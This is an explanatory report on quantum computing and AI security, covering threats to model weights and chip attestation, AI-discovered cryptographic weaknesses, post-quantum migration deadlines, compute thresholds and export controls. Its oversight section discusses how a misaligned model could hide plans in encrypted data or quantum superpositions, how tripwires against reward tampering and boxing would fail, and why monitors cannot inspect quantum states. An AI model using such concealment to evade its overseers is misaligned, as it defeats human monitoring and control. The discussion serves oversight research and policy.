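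Each modern web connection creates a new key, so an attacker must run Shor's algorithm separately for every recorded connection. One machine could break about 26,000 keys a year at 20 minutes per key, but only 36 at 10 days per key. The first such machines would therefore suit an attacker who knows which recordings are valuable, and recordings of model weights being transferred are an obvious choice.

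Stolen weights lose much of their commercial value with age. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the leading models of 2032 would have used more than 15,000 times as much as those of 2026, and even at 2.5-fold growth they would have used about 240 times as much. But a model that can find software flaws or help design a pathogen can still do so years later. Recordings can also contain customers' conversations, research plans and passwords, some of which stay sensitive for decades.

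Forging signatures is a different kind of threat, because an attacker must first be able to calculate a private key. According to Babbush and colleagues, the uses of elliptic curves include software and firmware updates, secure boot (the check a computer makes on its operating system at start-up) and administrative access to cloud servers. An attacker with the private key used to sign updates could sign a malicious version that every machine would accept. Update keys often stay in use for years, so even a slow quantum computer would have time to break one.

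AI chips depend on signatures too. Some sign a report on the software they are running, and an AI company can require this report before it sends the chip a key to decrypt model weights. An attacker who could forge the report could obtain the weights without stealing a chip. Governments might also use signed reports to check where chips are, or whether a company or country is keeping to an agreement on AI training. If those signatures used RSA or elliptic curves, a government with a quantum computer could fake compliance or fabricate evidence that a rival had cheated. Old signed logs would also become unreliable unless someone had stored an independent fingerprint of the original, because a forger could backdate a fake.

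| Protection | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|
| Traffic whose keys came from RSA or elliptic curves | readable, including recordings made today |
| Traffic that also uses a post-quantum key exchange | no practical attack known |
| Files encrypted with AES-256 | safe, unless RSA or elliptic curves protect the AES key |
| Updates, logins and chip reports signed with RSA or elliptic curves | open to forgery once the machine exists |
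| Weights that an insider or intruder can already reach | no change |

The last row probably accounts for most of the current risk to model weights. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches. Thieves can steal weights without Shor's algorithm if they can trick an employee or exploit a software flaw.

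### Post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and replaces RSA and elliptic-curve schemes with ones based on problems that have no known fast quantum solution. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions.

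One of these lattice problems amounts to solving equations that contain small errors. For example, suppose the secret numbers are 2 and 5, and only remainders after division by 17 are kept. The sum 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 is 26, which leaves 9, but the published equation gives the answer as 10. School algebra could recover both secrets from two equations with exact answers, but when the answers contain small random errors, each step of the algebra makes those errors larger, until they hide the secrets. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 secret numbers.

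ML-KEM keeps its keys short by arranging the equations in blocks of 256, where one row of a block determines all the others. Cryptographers call this a structured lattice. Until recently, the structure had not helped attackers. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted a security analysis by ML-KEM's designers which stated that the best known attacks did not use the structure. The blog warned against relying on lattices alone and argued for keeping hybrids, which combine a lattice scheme with an older one.

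Chrome, Firefox, Safari and other browsers already use hybrids that pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve called X25519, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic (*An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography*, 2026). Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70% of browser traffic to Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, now has this protection. Signatures mostly don't use post-quantum algorithms yet. One difficulty is that an ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature.

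### The lattice attack of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. An internal research version of its Claude model found the results. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure in the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three strengthen the case for lattices without that structure.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group is a panel of 21 cryptographers, several of whom saw the results two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, for a fixed number of blocks, as

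n^O(log n)

where n is the size of each block. Cryptographers had expected the time to grow roughly exponentially. Ignoring constants, increasing n from 256 to 1,024 would raise an exponential time from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴, but would raise n^(log n) only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰.

The constants make the attack useless against the real standards. CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest versions. A quantum computer performing a billion operations per second for the age of the universe would complete about 2⁸⁸. Older attacks need vastly less computation, but still far too much to be practical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also gain security by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, so the attack's improvement as n grows does not directly apply to them.

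CIRG nevertheless expects someone to improve the attack soon, though it considers it an open question whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the transition, because a quantum computer needs far fewer resources to break RSA and elliptic curves than this attack would take. It also advises organisations to use the highest security level they can and to design systems in which a scheme can be replaced quickly. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. NIST has chosen HQC, a scheme built on different mathematics, as a backup.

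### The undisclosed weaknesses

Two days later, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its press release, the agency mentioned discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The agencies did not name an affected algorithm in any of these statements.

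In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so updating software alone would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Many news reports confused these discoveries with the lattice papers, which are separate.

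Outsiders have tried to work out which systems are affected. The NSA's advisory asks operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The curves to look for include P-256 and X25519, which are common in browsers. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* quotes a cryptographer who infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. The security firm Bitsight considers the same list an inventory, not evidence of a break. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, attended a confidential briefing and afterwards advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

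Nobody outside the briefings can settle this. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. But the actions of those who do know provide some evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the migration of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. This disrupts other work, so companies would be unlikely to do it for a purely theoretical result. Cloudflare also brought its deadline forward, though it sells post-quantum services.

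### Whether AI threatens encryption before quantum hardware does

AI has already produced working cryptographic attacks that run on ordinary computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature standard. Anthropic's code recovers a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). Anyone can check the result by running the code. No production system used HAWK, but the case shows that AI can find a practical attack on a scheme that specialists were still considering for use.

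The same model also improved an attack on AES by removing a step that required 256 guesses. That attack covers only seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and still needs an impractical amount of data, so AES remains secure. Other AI research has also contributed to new classical attacks on structured lattices, which CIRG mentions. These attacks run in slightly less than exponential time and build on OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems.

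A mathematical attack can appear with much less warning than a quantum computer. Building a machine with 26,000 or 500,000 good qubits takes years, and outsiders can follow at least some of the progress. An attack that runs on ordinary computers is usable as soon as someone finds it, and another laboratory or government could find the same one. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge this and say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

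AI therefore looks like the more urgent threat to RSA and elliptic curves, although the public evidence does not show how severe it is. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. The undisclosed weaknesses might make an attack possible but still enormously difficult, or they might affect only some curves. If they allow a practical classical attack on 256-bit curves, the quantum estimates for those curves will hardly matter.

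Moving to post-quantum cryptography protects against both threats for now, but AI could also find a flaw in the replacements. Structured lattices are much younger than RSA as a basis for encryption, and the November result shows that their structure can help an attacker in principle. Hybrids, which combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, reduce this risk because an attacker must break both to read the traffic. If the 256-bit curves are already weak, however, a hybrid depends on ML-KEM alone.

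### Migration deadlines

Deadlines for phasing out quantum-vulnerable algorithms have moved closer, and some may change again soon. Reviery's *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026) notes that NIST promised on 3 December to publish a "more aggressive" timetable. NIST's 2024 draft would have disallowed the algorithms after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its dates and told most users to take a measured approach.

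| Organisation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US national security systems | new equipment must support the NSA's post-quantum suite, CNSA 2.0, from 1 January 2027 |
| Google Chrome | stops trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys on 15 March 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | own systems by mid-2027, critical ones earlier |
| Cloudflare | fully post-quantum in 2027, previously 2029 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | highest-priority systems by 1 January 2031 |
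| Japanese government agencies | 2035 in principle |

Otto (2026) points out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US deadline is less than a month away. The deadline applies to owners and suppliers of national security systems, and to AI companies only when they sell to those owners or suppliers.

A deadline for new traffic does not protect recordings that attackers already hold. If an AI company must keep its customers' data secret for ten years and finishes its migration in mid-2027, traffic recorded just before that date stays sensitive until 2037. Several of the hardware roadmaps, if met, would produce a machine able to decrypt it by then. The company can still replace passwords and access keys sent over the old connections, but it cannot take back recorded model weights or conversations.

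Chips are harder to fix than network connections because the key that a chip uses to check its first piece of software is often permanent, while a company can update a browser or a server overnight. The NSA warns that such hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and advises buyers to require quantum-resistant signatures now. AI companies are buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year. Chips that can verify only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures may need replacing before anyone can rely on them to protect weights or to prove compliance with an agreement.

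## Monitoring and regulating AI that uses quantum processors

People overseeing an AI system need to see what it is computing and measure how much computing went into it. Quantum processors complicate both tasks because nobody can read a quantum state in the middle of a calculation, and a quantum gate is not one of the arithmetic operations that AI laws count. How much this matters depends on how much of an AI system ever runs on quantum hardware.

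### Sevilla and Moreno's argument

The main paper on quantum computing and AI alignment is still the one that Sevilla and Moreno wrote in 2019 and labelled exploratory. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The paper reasons from three rules of thumb:

- Speedup: a quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than a classical one, and usually only quadratically faster.
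- Obfuscation: there is no efficient way to read its state while it runs.
- Isolation: it cannot interact with the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition.

Sevilla and Moreno conclude from the first rule that most safety researchers can treat a quantum computer as a fast ordinary computer. Researchers usually state a problem precisely, then find a slow solution, and later a practical one. Quantum computing has helped with the later stages by speeding up solutions to problems already stated precisely. Researchers had not agreed on a precise statement of the alignment problem in 2019, so faster computers would not have removed the main obstacle.

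Sevilla and Moreno also divide safety work into incentive design, which means building a system whose own goals are safe, and active oversight, which means watching a system that may be unsafe and intervening. They argue that incentive design should not depend on hardware, because a design that is safe only while the system lacks exponentially more computing power isn't really safe. Obfuscation matters only for active oversight. They reviewed three research agendas, found that most of the work concerned incentive design, and judged that quantum computing was unlikely to be relevant.

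Both premises are now dated. Much alignment research now consists of experiments on trained language models, which don't require a precise statement of the whole problem. Active oversight has also become central. AI companies monitor their agents' actions and written reasoning, and interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network to find out what they represent. Obfuscation would be a serious problem if the models ran on quantum hardware, but they run on GPUs, and no known quantum algorithm gives companies a reason to move them. The 2019 conclusion therefore still holds, though now mainly because the models don't run on quantum hardware.

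### What an overseer can see

On an ordinary chip, a monitor can copy any number from memory without disturbing the computation. Measuring a quantum state destroys its superposition, and the no-cloning theorem rules out copying it first. A monitor can stop the program partway, measure the qubits and start again, but each run gives only one bit per qubit. A 50-qubit state has about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, and reconstructing an unknown state takes at least roughly that many runs. At 22 microseconds per run, the speed of IBM's Nighthawk in the sampling experiment, this would take almost 800 years.

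Testing a specific guess about a quantum state is much faster. The swap test estimates how similar two quantum states are, and the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on how many qubits they have. A precision of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 runs, or about a fifth of a second at Nighthawk's speed. An overseer who can prepare the expected state can therefore check for it, but has no comparable way to search for something unexpected.

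These limits apply only to the quantum part of a system. If a language model on GPUs sends a problem to a quantum processor, the overseer can record the list of gates, the input data and the measurement results, and can read the model's internal numbers before and after the call. A processor with 100 logical qubits returns at most 100 bits at the end of each run. Unless the machine keeps a quantum memory running between calls, the quantum state then disappears, so the model cannot store a long-term plan there and anything it uses later has to come back as ordinary data.

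A complete list of gates doesn't always reveal what a circuit is for. The designers of the peaked circuits described earlier hid an output string that a reader cannot find just by reading the gates. A misaligned model could also hide its plans by encrypting them in ordinary data, which Sevilla and Moreno think may be easier than hiding them in a superposition. However, encryption looks suspicious in a system that has no need for it, while superpositions are a normal part of quantum computing. One precaution would be to let a model call only circuits that people have already reviewed.

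### Four possible exceptions

Sevilla and Moreno name four areas of oversight where quantum computing might matter, including tripwires, which raise an alarm or stop a system that tries to tamper with its reward, the score it learns to increase. A tripwire that reads internal states would not work inside a quantum computation, so they sketch a quantum version. The program tests for a forbidden condition in every branch of the superposition, sets a flag qubit to 1 wherever the condition holds, and freezes that branch. If the flagged branches have a total probability of one in a million, finding them by simple repetition takes about a million runs. Amplitude estimation, a relative of Grover's search, needs on the order of a thousand steps. But somebody must first write the condition as a circuit, and nobody knows how to do that for a concept as vague as deception.

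Two more exceptions assume that the overseer has a quantum computer and the AI system does not. In adversarial blinding, the overseer bases the reward on a probability distribution that no classical computer can calculate efficiently, which makes the reward harder to manipulate. In informed oversight, the overseer runs checks that would take the system exponentially longer. Sevilla and Moreno were unsure whether anyone could reliably keep the system away from quantum hardware. Cloud services make that harder because customers can run circuits on machines such as Nighthawk over the internet. The overseer's advantage would also cover only problems with the right mathematical structure. For judging whether a plan or software is safe, the only known quantum speedups are the modest ones for search.

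The last exception concerns side effects and "boxing", the attempt to isolate an AI system from the world. Outside contact disturbs a superposition, but an overseer can't detect an escape by looking for the disturbance, because a qubit that reads 0 may have been 0 all along, or the measurement itself may have collapsed it. Isolation also doesn't stop a program from sending a message out, though the program loses part of its superposition by doing so.

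### Checking a quantum computer's answer

An overseer who cannot inspect a quantum computation may still be able to check its result. Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, but many other answers cannot be checked so easily. In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether a user with only a classical computer could check any efficient quantum computation. Early protocols either gave the user a small quantum computer or relied on two entangled quantum machines that could not communicate. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) describes a protocol that needs only a classical user and one untrusted quantum machine.

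The user first turns a yes-or-no question about a quantum program into a list of small constraints on a set of qubits. If the answer is yes, some state of the qubits violates few of the constraints, which physicists describe as having low energy. If the answer is no, every state has a higher energy. Estimating the energy requires measuring each qubit either directly or after a Hadamard gate. Mahadev's protocol forces the untrusted machine to carry out these measurements as if the user controlled it, in four messages:

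1. For each qubit, the user sends a function whose every output y comes from two different inputs, x₀ and x₁. A secret key lets the user recover both inputs from y. Without the key, even a quantum computer cannot feasibly find both.
2. The machine links its qubit, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, to one such pair, producing a|0⟩|x₀⟩ + b|1⟩|x₁⟩. It sends y to the user, which commits it to that state.
3. The user chooses at random between a test and a real measurement.
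4. In a test, the machine measures everything directly and must return an input that gives y. In a real measurement, it applies Hadamard gates first and returns one bit and a string of bits, d.

The bit from a real measurement is encoded. For example, if x₀ is 01 and x₁ is 11, they differ in just the first digit, so the user flips the returned bit only if d has a 1 in that position. The machine doesn't have both inputs, so it cannot work out which bit would produce a favourable result. For qubits that need a direct measurement, the user secretly sends another kind of function, which the machine cannot distinguish from the first and for which y already determines the result.

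If the true answer is no, a cheating machine has at most a three-quarters chance of passing one run, according to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019). Its chance of passing 50 runs in a row would then be at most about 1 in 1.8 million. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) replaces the exchange of messages with an initial setup and makes the chance of error negligible. *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) describes reducing the number of messages without a setup as still an open problem.

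The guarantee depends on learning with errors, the noisy-equation problem described in the previous section, being hard to solve. A machine that could solve it could find both inputs and cheat. Mahadev uses the version of the problem without the extra structure that the lattice attack of November 2026 exploits.

The protocol is far too slow for practical use. *Computationally-secure and composable remote state preparation* (2019) estimates that checking a program of T gates takes on the order of T² copies of the low-energy state, using the best construction known at the time. A program of 100 million gates, the number planned for IBM's Starling, would need about 10¹⁶ copies. Preparing them at a million copies per second would take more than 300 years.

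Even fast verification would establish only that the answer to the stated problem is correct. It would not show why an AI system submitted the problem, whether the answer is dangerous, or what else the quantum computer was used to compute. For example, a model could use a quantum computer to break an encryption key and receive a verified answer.

Researchers have also begun to study whether quantum machine-learning models give reliable predictions. Kempkes and colleagues look for inputs on which trained circuits disagree even though they all fit the training data. Training many circuits to compare them takes a lot of computing, so their method examines one trained circuit and finds small changes to its settings that barely affect its fit to the data. If those changes would alter a new prediction, the method flags that prediction as untrustworthy. On a small dataset of iris flowers, the method's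 warning score correlated at 0.86 with the actual disagreement among 20 circuits. The method needs only the circuit's outputs and how they respond to its settings, so it still works when the circuit is obfuscated. Kempkes and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper on measuring uncertainty in quantum models.

### Compute thresholds in AI laws

Several AI laws use training compute as a rough sign that a model may be dangerous. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above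 both thresholds.

Quantum gates are neither integer nor floating-point operations, so on a plain reading they don't count towards either threshold. Even if each gate counted as one operation, a quantum computer that performed 100,000 Toffoli gates per second for a year would reach only about 3 × 10¹² operations. The EU threshold is about three trillion times higher.

A developer could in theory avoid the compute thresholds by moving part of the training to a quantum processor, which would lower the count of classical operations. But the quantum processor would have to take over 80% of Grok 4's training to bring it below California's threshold, and 98% to bring it below the EU's. No known quantum algorithm could take over nearly that much. Better classical algorithms are a more immediate problem for these laws. If they keep reducing the compute needed for a given performance threefold a year,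 they will take about 18 months to achieve the fivefold reduction that would bring Grok 4 below California's threshold.

If someone found a practical quantum training method, regulators could try to count the classical operations it replaced. That number would fall whenever someone found a more efficient classical method, as estimates for Sycamore's sampling task did. Measuring what a model can do would work better. The AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and update the threshold as technology changes. California's law requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the law's definitions need updating. Neither law needs a quantum clause now, although requiring disclosure of any substantial use of quantum hardware in training would be a simple safeguard.

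### Export controls on quantum computers

Export regulators have already had to measure quantum computers without using FLOP. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) lists ordinary computers by their rate of 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and assigns zero to any processor that can't do it. It therefore has a separate entry for quantum computers, in force since 15 November 2025. Its limits for quantum computers match those in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency.

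| Working physical qubits | Controlled if the average controlled-NOT error is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | any value |

The limits fall close to today's best machines. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.1%, ten times too high for the first row to apply. With two more qubits, it would be at the limit. The controls would cover Willow and Nighthawk, with 105 and 120 qubits, only if their average errors were at the lowest end of the usual range for superconducting chips. Starling's 200 logical qubits would require about 4,800 physical qubits at the gross code's ratio, so the controls would cover it at any error rate.

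Both entries also cover specially designed qubit chips and control components. Related controls cover software and technical knowledge. The entries exempt annealers, which search for good solutions to optimization problems by slowly changing the machine's settings instead of applying gates. Exporting a controlled machine from the United States requires a licence for every destination except countries with equivalent controls. Officials presume approval for a group of partner countries and denial for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. However, a general licence lets most people from those countries work with controlled quantum technology at US organizations, subject to annual reports.

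According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the export controls are national and EU measures because Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on such exports, since 2022. The European Commission announced another update of its control list in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) mentions new entries for computing chips and chipmaking equipment but none for quantum computers.

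Counting physical qubits ignores how well a machine encodes them, but the 2,000-qubit threshold in the last row makes up for this, since the smallest published designs for breaking encryption use about 10,000. The more likely problem is that the controls will soon cover almost every useful machine, including those for chemistry. QuIC, a European quantum industry group, already wants faster licensing, though Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Export Controls*, points out that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take.

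Remote access is a larger gap, because the quantum entries cover machines, parts, software and knowledge, and a customer abroad can use a quantum computer over the internet without importing any of them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) addresses the same problem for AI chips by restricting chip exports to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A similar rule for quantum computers would make sense before machines can break encryption, though today's machines give remote users no known advantage in AI.

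### Whether scarce hardware makes oversight easier

Sevilla and Moreno left open whether regulators could monitor laboratories with quantum computers, and how the concentration of this hardware might affect the development of advanced AI. In some ways quantum computers are easier to monitor than AI chips. Only a few organizations can build the most advanced ones, and many users reach them through a cloud service whose operator receives every program. Codebreaking programs are very long, so an operator could review every program of similar length and ask the user what it is for.

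Screening would miss some programs, because users can write the same calculation as many different circuits and the operator may not recognise a disguised one. Protocols for "blind" quantum computing let a customer hide the program from the operator. Mahadev's verification protocol doesn't do this, because the machine must be given the circuit. A regulator could require cloud operators to refuse blind programs above a certain size, but that would not help when the operator is itself a government or company that wants to conceal what it runs.

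Only a few companies build quantum processors, but no single authority controls them all. The team at Hefei matched Google's distance-7 result despite US export controls, and engineers are developing processors based on superconducting circuits, ions and atoms, which rely on different suppliers. Governments also want their own quantum industries. The EU's proposed Quantum Act would exclude companies under non-EU control from public quantum contracts, according to *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026).

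Control over scarce hardware gives regulators leverage over AI developers only if the developers need that hardware. Developers need GPUs to train leading models but do not need quantum computers, so inspecting every quantum computer would reveal almost nothing about who is training those models. If a quantum algorithm took over an essential part of training, the few organizations with large quantum computers would be easier to monitor, but they would also have an advantage that competitors could not quickly match.
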